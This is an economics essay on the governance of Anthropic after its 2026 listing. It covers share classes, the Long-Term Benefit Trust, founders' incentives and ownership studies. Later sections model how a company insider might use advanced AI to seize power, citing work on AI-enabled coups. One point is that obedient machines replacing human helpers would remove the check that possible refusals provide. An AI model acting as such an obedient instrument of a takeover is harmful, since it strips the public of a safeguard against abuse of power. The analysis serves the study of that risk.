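Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on November 19, 2026. When the offering closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The buyers received only one of the five classes in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

| Class | Main holders | Claim to profit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
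| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, adding up to 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

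The founders' profit comes from their Class A shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the filing that each founder owns about 240 million. Each stake is worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4% of the company, and the seven together own about 10%.

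The control held by Anthropic's seven founders comes from a single Class F share. It carries 50.1% of the general vote however many ordinary shares the founders own, and issuing more stock can't dilute it. The founders can also vote their Class A shares. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Those stakes and the benefit fund's shares make up about a third of the company and carry no general votes, so the founders' own shares are about 15% of Class A. If all seven voted together, they would have about 57% of the general vote.

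*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) lists the members of the founders' company as the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Class A holders therefore decide the matter only when the founders are deadlocked.

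This makes the group harder to capture than a single controller. While all seven remain, at least four must agree, and those four have about 5.7% of the profit between them. The Class F share lapses only if the number of founders who are members of the company stays below three for 90 days. If membership fell to three, two people with a combined 2.8% of the profit could cast 50.1% of the votes. Founders may also name successors in a confidential ranking, so shareholders may not know who is next in line.

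After the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that companies once commonly used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers. A bidder would have to win several annual elections to replace the directors ordinary shareholders elect, and still would not control the board while the trust could elect most of it.

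### The trust above the founders

Zuckerberg and Musk have enough votes to choose their companies' boards. Anthropic's founders cannot choose theirs, because the general shareholder vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, although one of those appointments needs further approval. So the founders can win almost any general shareholder vote and still face a board whose majority they did not choose. That majority could presumably dismiss a founder who was chief executive.

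The trust has no claim to Anthropic's profit, and the company describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They include a global health leader, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, and influence the company mainly by choosing directors. They could not themselves block the release of a model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found it unclear from the prospectus who would have the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

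Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. This protects them from shareholders who want more profit, but it also means nobody outside the trust routinely judges whether they are doing the job well. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees. Before appointing a new trustee, the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

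A trust with no financial stake in a company can be lax in overseeing it. One of the four directors whom Anthropic's trust had elected resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not filled the seat by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. A careful search takes time, so the delay doesn't prove neglect. But the trust went several months without the board majority it was entitled to elect, and no trustee lost money because of it.

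Outsiders have had difficulty establishing who can change the trust's powers. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a trust that would at first elect one of five directors and later elect a majority. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The pseudonymous author loops found no such power in the charter of September 2026, which allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. But the trust also had its own agreement, which was not public, and loops presumed that a large majority of shareholders could use it to dissolve the trust.

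Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, the founders monitor the company, the trust monitors the founders, and the founders and employees together can discipline the trust. This structure resembles Hurwicz's circle of three guards, and it depends on employees being willing to side with the trust in a serious dispute. They might not be, because founders influence their careers and many employees at AI companies own shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, a staff revolt helped to bring him back within four days.

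Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but regards it as a body for good governance and not specifically for AI safety. Honest and diligent trustees can still approve a dangerous system because they don't understand the risk, and neither a salary nor a share of the profit would correct that lack of understanding.

### The price of a worse plan

A controller with a much larger share of the votes than of the profit is dangerous to other shareholders if the controller wants something they don't. Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for gains that only the controller enjoys, such as perquisites, prestige, jobs for friends and the pleasure of running a larger company. In *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) worked out when a controller will choose a less valuable plan to get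 these benefits.

Suppose a controller has a fraction *a* of the profit and must choose between two plans. The worse plan reduces the total value of the company's shares by *L*, but gives the controller an extra private benefit worth *b*. The controller's own shares lose *aL*, so the controller prefers the worse plan if

*b* > *aL*.

The plan wastes value if the controller gains less than all the shareholders together lose, that is, if *b* < *L*. So the controller will choose a wasteful plan whenever *b* lies between *aL* and *L*. This range widens as the controller's stake shrinks, and it disappears when the controller owns the whole company, because *a* then equals 1.

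For a plan that would destroy $10 billion of shareholder value, the figures are:

| Controller's share of the profit | Private benefit needed to prefer the plan | Shareholder loss that $1 of private benefit can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 48%, as reported for Musk | $4.8 billion | $2.08 |
| 14%, about Zuckerberg's share | $1.4 billion | $7 |
| 1.4%, one Anthropic founder | $140 million | $71 |
| 0.28%, the same founder after giving away 80% | $28 million | $357 |

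The last column is 1/*a*, which rises faster as the stake gets smaller. When a controller's stake falls from 50% to 40%, the loss that a dollar of private benefit can outweigh rises from $2 to $2.50, but when the stake falls from 2% to 1%, that loss rises from $50 to $100. A founder with a small stake can therefore make the problem much worse by selling a little more.

No Anthropic founder can make this trade alone through the Class F share. Four founders would each need a private benefit of more than $140 million, or $560 million altogether, which is still much less than the $4.8 billion Musk would need. And many private benefits, such as prestige, are things that four people can enjoy at once.

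Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis applied the same reasoning to a company's size. Suppose a company could pay $10 billion to shareholders or spend it on an expansion worth only $9 billion. A founder with 14% of the profit would lose $140 million by expanding, but will do so if running the larger company is worth more than that to the founder. A founder may also reject a buyer who would manage the company better, unless the founder's share of the higher price makes up for losing the job.

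The 80% pledge by Anthropic's founders complicates the last row of the table. A pledge is not yet a gift, and someone who intends to give money away may care a great deal about how much there will be to give. Suppose a founder values each dollar that goes to charity at *g* times a dollar kept. The founder's effective share of the profit is then

1.4% × (0.2 + 0.8*g*).

If *g* is 1, the pledge changes nothing and the private benefit needed is still $140 million. If *g* is 0, it is $28 million. A founder who values charity's money half as much as their own has an effective share of 0.84% and would need a private benefit of $84 million.

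Founders can give away shares without giving up votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. Lichtenberg observed that each founder would keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98% of their shares. Donating shares can therefore reduce the founders' financial losses from a bad decision without reducing their power to make one, though this is not a reason to suspect their motives.

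A founder's small percentage stake is much less of a problem for slackness than for pet projects. Effort depends on how many dollars are at stake compared with the trouble of earning them. At the offer price Anthropic is worth about $1.4 trillion, so a founder whose hard work raised its value by 1% would add $14 billion. The founder's own shares would gain about $200 million, or $40 million after the promised gifts, which most people would consider ample reward for the extra work. The same stake may give the founder very little reason to resist a pet project, because the private benefits may grow along with the company.

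### A thin claim makes caution cheap

The same inequality can also benefit the public. Suppose a founder thinks a new model is dangerous, and delaying it would cost shareholders $10 billion. A founder with 48% of the company would lose $4.8 billion, while an Anthropic founder would lose no more than $140 million. Someone with a modest conscience might accept the smaller loss but not the larger one.

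Let *L* again be what the shareholders would lose, this time from the delay, and let *H* be the harm to outsiders that it would prevent. Suppose the founder cares about a dollar of harm to strangers *w* times as much as about a dollar of personal wealth. The founder delays if

*wH* > *aL*.

If everyone counts equally, the company should delay when *H* > *L*. The founder's choice matches this rule exactly when *w* = *a*. So a founder who owns the whole company would have to care about strangers' money as much as their own, while a founder who owns 1.4% would have to care only 1.4% as much.

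If *w* is 2% for a founder, and a delay would prevent $30 billion of harm, the founder weighs that harm like a personal loss of $600 million. A founder who owns 48% of the company would still release the model, because the delay would cost them $4.8 billion. A founder who owns 1.4% would delay, because they would lose only $140 million.

A founder's stake can also be too small by this standard. If the release would do only $5 billion of harm, the shareholders would gain more than that. A founder who feels the harm as a loss of $100 million would release the model with a 1.4% stake but hold it back with 0.28%. Many people would accept some excess caution about dangerous technology, but shareholders would pay for it without the votes to object.

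This argument is similar to Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for paying a head with two jobs a flat salary. It assumes that the founder's other motives don't favour a release. If being first brought fame worth $1 billion to the founder, that would outweigh the founder's $600 million of conscience even with no shares at all. A small stake removes much of the financial temptation, so the decision depends mainly on the founder's other motives. Founders who want power more than money are a different problem, since their gain may come from the same acts that endanger the public.

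Founders cannot always afford to be cautious, even though caution costs them little personally, because a company that needs outside money must keep its funders willing to pay. Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Zinner calculates that $70.7 billion of this falls due within a year. Google has no general vote at Anthropic, but Rijo found that it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A delay that cost each founder $140 million might also cost the company some of that funding. Suppliers can therefore put pressure on the company without votes, although Zinner found no evidence that they had used their contracts to do so.

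Anthropic's filing gives some evidence of what its founders intend. Mowshowitz read it to mean that the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it, but would not slow the development of advanced AI unless its rivals did too. This may be sensible, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one. But it shows that a small claim to profit doesn't by itself lead a founder to give profit up.

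### What share prices reveal about founders' control

Economists have tried for decades to find out whether owning stock does more to discipline managers or to entrench them. They usually compare the market values of companies whose managers own different amounts of stock.

Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, studied 371 of the largest American companies in 1980. They measured performance by Tobin's *Q*, which divides a company's market value by the cost of replacing its assets. A company with a *Q* of 2 is worth twice what it would cost to rebuild, which may mean that its managers use the assets well. They then looked at how *Q* varied with the percentage of the shares that the board of directors owned:

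| Shares owned by the board | As ownership rises, *Q* |
|---|---|
| 0% to 5% | rises |
| 5% to 25% | falls |
| Over 25% | rises slightly |

Discipline and entrenchment together can explain this pattern. A manager whose stake rises from 1% to 4% has more reason to care about the share price but is still fairly easy to remove. Between 5% and 25%, each additional share makes removal harder, and the harm from this may outweigh the benefit of the extra incentive. Beyond some point the manager is already secure, so further shares mainly add to the incentive. Morck and colleagues also found that among older companies, *Q* was lower under a member of the founding family than under an unrelated manager.

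The curve describes companies where shares usually brought votes in proportion, so we can't learn much from it about founders who have one without the other. If we placed today's founders on it, Zuckerberg's 14% would fall in the middle stretch and Musk's 48% in the last. An Anthropic founder's 1.4% would fall in the first, where managers were easiest to remove, although the Class F share protects the founders' seats in the general vote. The turning points were also not very stable. McConnell and Servaes (1990), in *Additional Evidence on Equity Ownership and Corporate Value*, used over a thousand companies and found that value rose until insiders owned about 40% to 50%, then fell slightly.

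Harold Demsetz raised the more basic objection that companies and investors choose their patterns of ownership. If each company already has roughly the ownership that suits it, comparing companies will show no clear relation between ownership and performance, even though forcing any one of them to change would do harm. Performance may also affect ownership, since managers who expect their company to do well have a reason to keep its stock.

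The results in Demsetz and Lehn's *The Structure of Corporate Ownership* (1985) fit this view. Among 511 large American companies, those with concentrated ownership were not significantly more profitable. But ownership was more concentrated where profits were less stable, as one would expect if owners watch more closely where managers are harder to judge. It was also more concentrated in newspapers, broadcasting and sports teams. Demsetz and Lehn suggested that people enjoy controlling such businesses for reasons other than profit, such as shaping public opinion or winning a championship.

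This objection is serious for anyone who wants to derive a rule about ownership from the curve, but it is less reassuring about safety. Investors who agree to buy shares in a company whose founder can't be removed can pay less for them. People whom the company's technology might injure have not agreed to anything, and the founders and investors have no reason to choose the ownership that would protect them.

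Companies with unequal votes provide a better test because they separate the two effects. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) examined American companies with two classes of stock between 1995 and 2002. On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the profit. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger share of the profit, and less when they had a larger share of the votes. We would expect both results from the inequality *b* > *aL*, because a larger *a* makes waste more expensive for the controller and more votes make it easier to get away with.

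Gompers and colleagues also tried to address Demsetz's objection by using features that make a company more likely to have two classes of stock but shouldn't otherwise affect its value, such as being named after a person. The resulting estimates were about the same size as the original ones but statistically weaker. The study is therefore good evidence that a vote-profit gap is associated with lower value, but only moderate evidence that it causes it. The average gap was 20 percentage points, less than half of Meta's or Alphabet's.

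More recent listings look better for founders. The finance professor Jay Ritter keeps a record of American companies that go public, and Lichtenberg drew these figures from it:

| | Share of new listings with more than one class of stock |
|---|---|
| Average over the previous four and a half decades | about 10% |
| All companies in 2025 | 41% |
| Technology companies in 2025 | 15 of 31, or 48% |

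Lichtenberg reported that Ritter also compared returns and found that, since 1980, technology companies that listed with unequal votes have outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class of shares trailed them by 2.4 points. On these numbers, a buyer who avoided companies whose founders had extra votes would have missed the better investments.

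There are good reasons to think the founders' votes were not the cause. Founders with very promising companies can demand terms that others can't, so the companies with unequal votes may have been stronger from the start. A few enormous successes can also raise an average a great deal.

Returns also measure something different from *Q*. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $100 under normal governance, but buyers pay only $80 because they fear that the founder will waste money. If these shares and the rest of the market then both rise by 10%, the buyers earn the same return as other investors, even though the founder's control still lowers the value of each share by $20 or more. The favourable returns show that investors underestimated these companies at the outset. They don't show that the companies would have been worth less with equal votes, so they don't really contradict Gompers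 and colleagues. Three years of returns may also be too short a period to reveal the losses caused by a founder who can stay in control for thirty years.

All of these studies measure a company's profits or its value to shareholders, and none measures public safety. A company could have an excellent share price because it saves money by skipping precautions that protect only outsiders. If a founder gave up $10 billion of profit to prevent $30 billion of harm to strangers, the company would look badly run by these measures.

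## Whether ownership restrains or rewards a seizure of power

Share prices are weak evidence of how the head of an AI company would treat people who own no shares in it. The worst thing the head could do to them is seize power, which here means using the company's technology to take control that belongs to a government or the public. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could, in the extreme, put almost all global power in the hands of a single country, company or even person.

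Nobody would try to seize power out of laziness, so owning the profit protects the public only if it makes the attempt a bad bargain for the owner. Alchian and Demsetz's conclusion rested on assumptions about who bears the consequences of the owner's acts, how much the owner can lose, whether other people can leave, and whether rivals can bid for the job. All of these assumptions are less secure for a seizure of power than for a lumber mill.

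### When the harm is the point

The factory owner who saved 100 by dumping waste wasn't trying to harm the neighbours. If a court makes the owner pay for the 300 of damage, the owner has a strong reason to find a cleaner method. But the head can't seize power without doing the harm, because the head gains the say that everyone else loses in how they live and who governs them.

The court must also be able to enforce its penalties. It can fine a careless polluter after the damage, and it can punish someone who tries to take over the state and fails, but someone who succeeds can ignore the court or replace the judges. So the law can't punish an owner for a successful takeover, which would do the most harm.

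Some ways of gaining power are less dramatic and may be legal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that companies with a temporary lead in AI might make it permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale, or by shaping national and international regulation. A company that managed this would earn more for its shareholders, so the residual claim would directly reward the head for taking power from other people.

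### Losses that stop at the company's value

Jensen and Meckling (1976) observed that nobody will lend $100 million to a company whose owner has put in only $10,000, because the owner would want to invest in ventures with a small chance of a large profit. The owner would keep most of any gains, while the lenders would bear most of any losses. Jensen and Meckling compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a very small stake of your own.

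Suppose a company owes its lenders 80 and can choose between two projects:

| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Company's income | 100 for certain | 160 or 20, equally likely |
| Average income | 100 | 90 |
| Average amount that lenders receive | 80 | 50 |
| Average amount left for shareholders | 20 | 40 |

The risky project is worse overall, but the shareholders prefer it. If *V* is the value of the whole project, *B* the lenders' part and *S* the shareholders' part, the shareholders gain

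*S*₂ − *S*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂) − (*V*₁ − *V*₂),

which is what the lenders lose minus what the company as a whole loses. Here it is 30 − 10, or 20.

Jensen and Meckling's conclusion is more favorable to ownership than this example suggests. Lenders who see the danger will pay only 50 for the company's promise of 80, so the owner bears the cost of their distrust. This gives the owner a good reason to reassure them, for instance by accepting restrictions in the loan contract or paying for an independent audit. But this works only because lenders can refuse to lend or ask for better terms. People whom an AI disaster might injure have made no loan, so they cannot pressure the owner in this way.

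People harmed by a company can sue afterwards, but they can recover only what the company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat liability for $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *h* the harm it would do and *y* the company's assets. Everyone together does best if the company minimises

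*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

But a company that can't lose more than its assets, and doesn't mind risk, minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

If *y* is smaller than *h*, the company takes too little care. The figures below are invented, in billions of dollars, for a disaster that would do 10,000 of harm. The last three columns add the cost of the precautions to the average loss.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total for everyone | Total for a company worth 1,000 | Total for a company worth 200 |
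|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4% | 400 | 40 | 8 |
| Basic | 20 | 1% | 120 | 30 | 22 |
| Full | 60 | 0.5% | 110 | 65 | 61 |

Full precautions are best for everyone taken together, but the larger company chooses the basic ones and the smaller company chooses none. This partly supports the view that owners with more to lose are more careful. But Shavell (2005) showed that people have the right incentives only if they own enough to cover the harm they might do.

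The founder's percentage of the company makes no difference in this example. A founder who owns a tenth of it pays a tenth of the cost of the precautions and suffers a tenth of the loss, so the best choice is the same as for a sole owner. A larger share makes the company more careful only if precautions take the founder's own time and effort, which the other shareholders don't pay for.

Shavell found that courts can do somewhat better by making companies pay only when they have been careless. A company worth 5,000 that had to pay for every disaster would choose the basic precautions, at a total cost of 70, over the full ones, at 85. If taking full precautions freed it from all liability, they would cost it only 60 and it would choose them, though the two smaller companies in the table still wouldn't.

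Governments can also require companies to buy insurance, hold a minimum amount of assets or follow safety rules. Insurance helps if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Otherwise it may make the company less careful, because the company no longer risks its own assets. Shavell also noted that the threat of prison can deter people who own too little to fear a lawsuit.

These remedies suit a careless release much better than a seizure of power. Insurance can't restore a country's self-government, and the threat of prison would do little to deter someone who expects to control the prisons.

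### How many people must agree

Alchian and Demsetz relied on people's freedom to quit to keep an owner in check. Someone trying to seize power faces a similar check, because they usually need other people's help. Soldiers can refuse an order, and engineers can walk out or warn the authorities. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this protects the public from a government. A government that antagonises its police and army too much risks being overthrown, and members of those forces can refuse particular orders. AI could weaken both protections by taking over much of the work of police and soldiers.

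*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) applies this concern to companies. Traditional coups need many conspirators, but highly advanced AI might let a small group carry one out. Its hypothetical plotters are an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the company's next system. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about the same danger.

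The more helpers a seizure of power needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose a plan fails if even one helper refuses, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. A plan that needs 100 helpers has about a 0.6% chance of succeeding without a refusal, while one that needs five has about a 77% chance. Real people influence one another, so the true figures would be different, but replacing most of the helpers with obedient machines would still remove most of the protection that possible refusals provide.

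Employees don't always use their power against the leader. In 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he was not "consistently candid" with it. A staff revolt helped to restore him and defeated the board, which was supposed to monitor him. Stokel-Walker notes that most of the directors who had removed Altman left after his return.

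An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. So we can't infer from this episode that the staff would have supported a leader who threatened the public. But they could have stopped such a leader by leaving, and they will lose that power if the company no longer needs them.

### Who would pay the most for the job

The monitor's right to sell the position lets a better manager buy it, but that right is a drawback if some buyers want to abuse the position.

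Suppose two people bid for control of a company whose profits are worth 100 to either of them. One of them also sees a one-in-ten chance of using the company's technology to gain power that they value at 500. If we ignore the penalty for failing, that bidder will pay up to 150 and the other only 100, so the company goes to the more dangerous person. The seller may not care, because they get the higher price and bear only a small part of the harm.

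Arrangements that stop outsiders from buying control of a company have some merit, because they keep a power-hungry billionaire from buying it. They also prevent a bidder from replacing the founder, who may then waste the shareholders' money for decades. Whether these arrangements make the public safer depends on the founder and on whoever succeeds the founder.

Rival companies may also restrain a company head who wants to seize power by developing equally powerful technology. This protection is weakest when one company has a decisive lead, which is also when an attempt would be most likely to succeed.

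### What a stake does to the odds

Defenders of ownership can reasonably reply that a rich owner could lose a whole fortune in a failed attempt to seize power. Barzel thought of an owner's capital as a bond that guarantees good behaviour towards employees, and it might guarantee good behaviour towards the public in the same way.

Let *S* be the stake that an insider would lose if the attempt failed, *G* what they would gain if it succeeded, on top of keeping the stake, and *p* the chance of success. On average the attempt brings

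*pG* − (1 − *p*)*S*.

Somebody who cares only about this average will try if it is positive, which means

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *G*).

The figures below could be in billions of dollars:

| Stake | Gain from success | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 10% |
| 200 | 180 | about 53% |
| 200 | 1,800 | 10% |

If the prize is 180 and the plan has a one-in-five chance of success, raising the insider's stake from 20 to 200 turns a good bet into a bad one. But if the prize grows in proportion to the stake, the larger stake adds no deterrence. In general, if the prize *G* is *k* times the stake *S*, the insider needs a 1/(1 + *k*) chance of success to break even, whatever the size of the stake.

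The effect of a larger stake therefore depends on why it is larger. If the board gives a founder more shares in the same company, the founder has more to lose, while the power that the company's technology could bring stays the same. But founders of AI companies have mostly become richer because their companies have become more valuable. A technology that makes a company ten times as valuable may also make it much more useful to somebody who wants to seize power, so the power a founder could gain may grow along with the founder's wealth.

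Several things weaken the deterrent. A person who loses a $200 billion fortune is not ten times as unhappy as one who loses $20 billion, because neither could have spent most of the money on themselves. If the larger loss feels only twice as bad, the stake of 200 works like a stake of 40, and the chance of success needed to justify an attempt falls from 53% to 18%. The deterrent would also be weaker if the company survived a failed attempt and the courts let the founder keep half the shares. The chance needed would then be about 36%.

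The deterrent also weakens when the company is in trouble. Suppose a rival is about to overtake it, and the founder's stake will fall from 200 to 20. Unless the prize shrinks too, a 10% chance of success is now enough to make a seizure worthwhile for the founder. Like Jensen and Meckling's gambler, an owner with little left to lose will try a long shot that a secure owner would reject.

An insider with a large stake loses more if the attempt fails, but that wealth may also improve the odds of success, since money can buy influence and help. By this arithmetic, a stake can be a powerful deterrent, but only when the prize is modest.

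### Whether the other shareholders would gain

So far, the prize has been assumed not to depend on how many shares the insider owns. But it can, because some kinds of power would make the whole company richer, while others would benefit only the person who seizes it. This difference determines whether ownership restrains or encourages the insider.

Let the company be worth *V* and let the insider own a fraction *a* of it. If the attempt succeeds, the company's value rises by *W*, and the insider also gets private power worth *b*. If it fails, the shares become worthless, and the insider suffers personal losses worth *J*, such as disgrace or prison. The insider then needs a chance of success above

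(*J* + *aV*) / (*J* + *aV* + *b* + *aW*).

The table shows the results when *V* is 1,000, *J* is 100 and *b* is 180. In the middle column the other shareholders gain nothing from a successful attempt. In the last column the company becomes ten times as valuable.

| Insider's share of the company | Chance needed if only the insider gains | Chance needed if the company also gains 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
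| None | 36% | 36% |
| 2% | 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 63% | 13% |

If only the insider gains, each extra share makes the attempt less attractive. If the company gains enormously, each extra share makes it more attractive, because the insider is entitled to part of the proceeds. A little algebra shows that adding shares deters the insider only if

*V*/*W* > *J*/*b*.

Shares restrain the insider when the ratio of what the company could lose to what it could gain is larger than the ratio of the insider's personal loss to the private gain. With these figures, shares restrain the insider if success would add less than 1,800 to the company's value, reward the attempt if it would add more, and make no difference if it would add exactly 1,800.

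A company that gained lasting dominance through patents or favourable regulation would fit the last column. The courts would still enforce shareholders' rights, so all shareholders would benefit from the profits. Founders with large stakes would have the most to gain, and the other shareholders might well support them.

A coup by one person is closer to the middle column. Shareholders receive dividends because the law requires the company to respect their rights, but someone who had overthrown the government could ignore those rights and take the company's income without owning any shares. So other shareholders have good reason to fear a coup, and the plotter's own shares matter mainly as something to lose if it fails.

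Ownership therefore discourages an outright coup, but perhaps not by much. If ruling a country were worth 18,000 to the insider, an attempt would be justified by about a 0.6% chance of success with no shares, and 1.6% with a fifth of the company. Either way, anyone who values power that highly would consider an attempt at very poor odds. It would help more to make the prize smaller, which is one purpose of a cap on profits, or to ensure that an attempt would almost certainly fail.

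### Shareholders who own a little of everything

Many shareholders own small pieces of thousands of companies through pension funds and index funds, so they have more reason than a founder to care about the rest of the economy. If an AI company profits by ruining other companies in which they hold shares, these investors may lose more than they gain.

Suppose an investor owns 1% of every listed company. An AI company can make 100 by doing 400 of harm to everybody else, and half of that harm falls on other listed companies. The investor gains 1 from the AI company and loses 2 on the others, so the investor wants it to stop. More generally, if the act adds *g* to the AI company's value, does harm *h* to others, and a fraction *m* of the harm falls on listed companies, the investor objects when

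*mh* > *g*.

Limited liability helps here because it makes people more willing to own shares in thousands of companies. Jensen and Meckling pointed out that if every shareholder were liable for a company's debts, each would have to keep track of those debts and of how much money the other shareholders had. Limited liability lets owners escape part of the harm they do, but it also makes it practical to own so many companies that some of that harm reaches them through their other holdings.

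But much of the harm from a seizure of power would never show up in share prices. Losing the right to vote out a government doesn't by itself make a supermarket chain less profitable, and people who own no shares lose their rights as well. If only a tenth of the 400 fell on listed companies, the investor would lose 0.4 and gain 1, so they would want the AI company to go ahead.

Investors who spread their money widely are also badly placed to act on their objections. They have little reason to watch any one company closely, as Fama observed. And if the founders hold most of the votes, as they do at the largest AI companies with unequal share classes, the investors can only complain or sell.

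Diversifying would change founders' incentives very little. Suppose a founder has $20 billion of shares in an AI company, or 1.4% of it, and exchanges half of them for an index fund that tracks a $100 trillion stock market. The founder now owns 0.7% of the company and 0.01% of the market. If the company gains $100 billion by doing $300 billion of damage to other listed companies, the founder makes $700 million on the shares and takes a net loss of about $20 million on the fund. An investor who owns the same fraction of every company would be a good judge of such a plan, but a founder would have to give up nearly all of their stake to become that investor.

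### Merchant captains and pirates

Some ships of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries had leaders who shared the profit, and others had leaders whom their subordinates could dismiss. The economist Peter Leeson compared them in *An-arrgh-chy* (2007) and in a later book, *The Invisible Hook*.

Merchant ships usually belonged to people who stayed on land. They could not see whether the sailors were working, so they gave the captain great authority over the crew. This left the problem of monitoring the captain. According to Times Higher Education's *Book of the week*, a review of the later book, owners often made captains shareholders in the ship or relied on family ties to keep them loyal. These arrangements reduced slacking by the captain, much as Alchian and Demsetz would have predicted.

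Captains' shares in the profit didn't protect the sailors. Captains used their authority to prey on their crews, for example by cutting their food or withholding part of their wages. Leeson attributed this to the concentration of power in the captain's hands, but a share of the profit can only have made such abuse more tempting. If a captain who owned a tenth of the venture saved £50 on food, he gained £5 and the other owners gained the rest.

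Pirates had stolen their ships, so they had no owners on land to satisfy, and each crew held its ship in common. Crews elected their captains and could depose them. They also elected a quartermaster, who distributed food and plunder, so a pirate captain had much less opportunity to cheat his men than a merchant captain did.

This evidence is only suggestive. The pirates owned the ship and also had votes, so we can't tell how much each protected them. They could also expect to hang if caught, and may have needed one another's trust more than merchant crews did. But the merchant captains show quite clearly that a share of the profit can make a leader loyal to the other owners while doing nothing for those under the leader's command.

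Pirate crews were fairly good at preventing captains from abusing them, but they still robbed other people. Each pirate had a share of the plunder, and their victims had no vote on the ship. Similarly, an AI company whose employees owned the shares and elected the chief executive might treat its staff very fairly. That would do little to protect the public if the employees all expected to profit from dominating it.

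### A leader without shares

If profit can reward the abuse of power, a leader with no claim to the profit may seem safer. OpenAI is a test case, because Sam Altman runs the company but has no direct equity in it. In an interview that Vanity Fair published in October 2026, he described an old investment through the start-up firm Y Combinator as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure". Dina (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* that Altman now regrets having no equity and called it a "trust-destroying thing", because most people don't think about the world that way.

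This is nearly the opposite of Hansmann's theory of why donors trust nonprofits, but both can be right. Donors mainly fear that a manager will pocket their money, while an investor or a member of the public may wonder what a very powerful executive with no shares wants instead of money. Money is at least a familiar motive that others can predict and bargain with.

When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that this "would be closer to true", explaining that he wanted to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. Many scientists and reformers could say the same about their work, and it is far from a confession that he wants to rule anyone. But a salary rule or a ban on owning shares can't remove this motive, which is his main one.

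In August 2026, Altman also warned that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, and said that people should "deeply control the future" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears*). He may be entirely sincere, but the statement is weak evidence about what he would do with such control, because someone who wanted it would also have good reason to say this in public.

A leader who owns no shares does lose little money by being cautious, as does a founder with a small stake. Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI would put its mission first after going public, even if the share price fell a lot, and that it was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Keeping that promise would cost him almost nothing because he has no shares. For the same reason, he wouldn't receive a large share of the proceeds if the company gained lasting dominance of its market.

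Whether a leader without shares, shown in the top row of the earlier table, is safer than the leaders in the other rows depends on the kind of abuse. Such a leader has less reason than a large shareholder to pursue dominance that would enrich the company, but also less to lose in a coup that would benefit only the leader. Disgrace and prison deter leaders whether or not they own shares.

It is less clear that giving such a leader shares would help. Altman said money used to motivate him strongly, but there is no more "stuff" he wants. If so, losing a large fortune would hurt him much less than one would expect from the amount, and the shares would do little to secure his good behaviour. They might reassure investors, who would know that he would lose money when they did. The public would still have to rely on somebody being able to remove him.

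## Capping the profit or sharing it with the public

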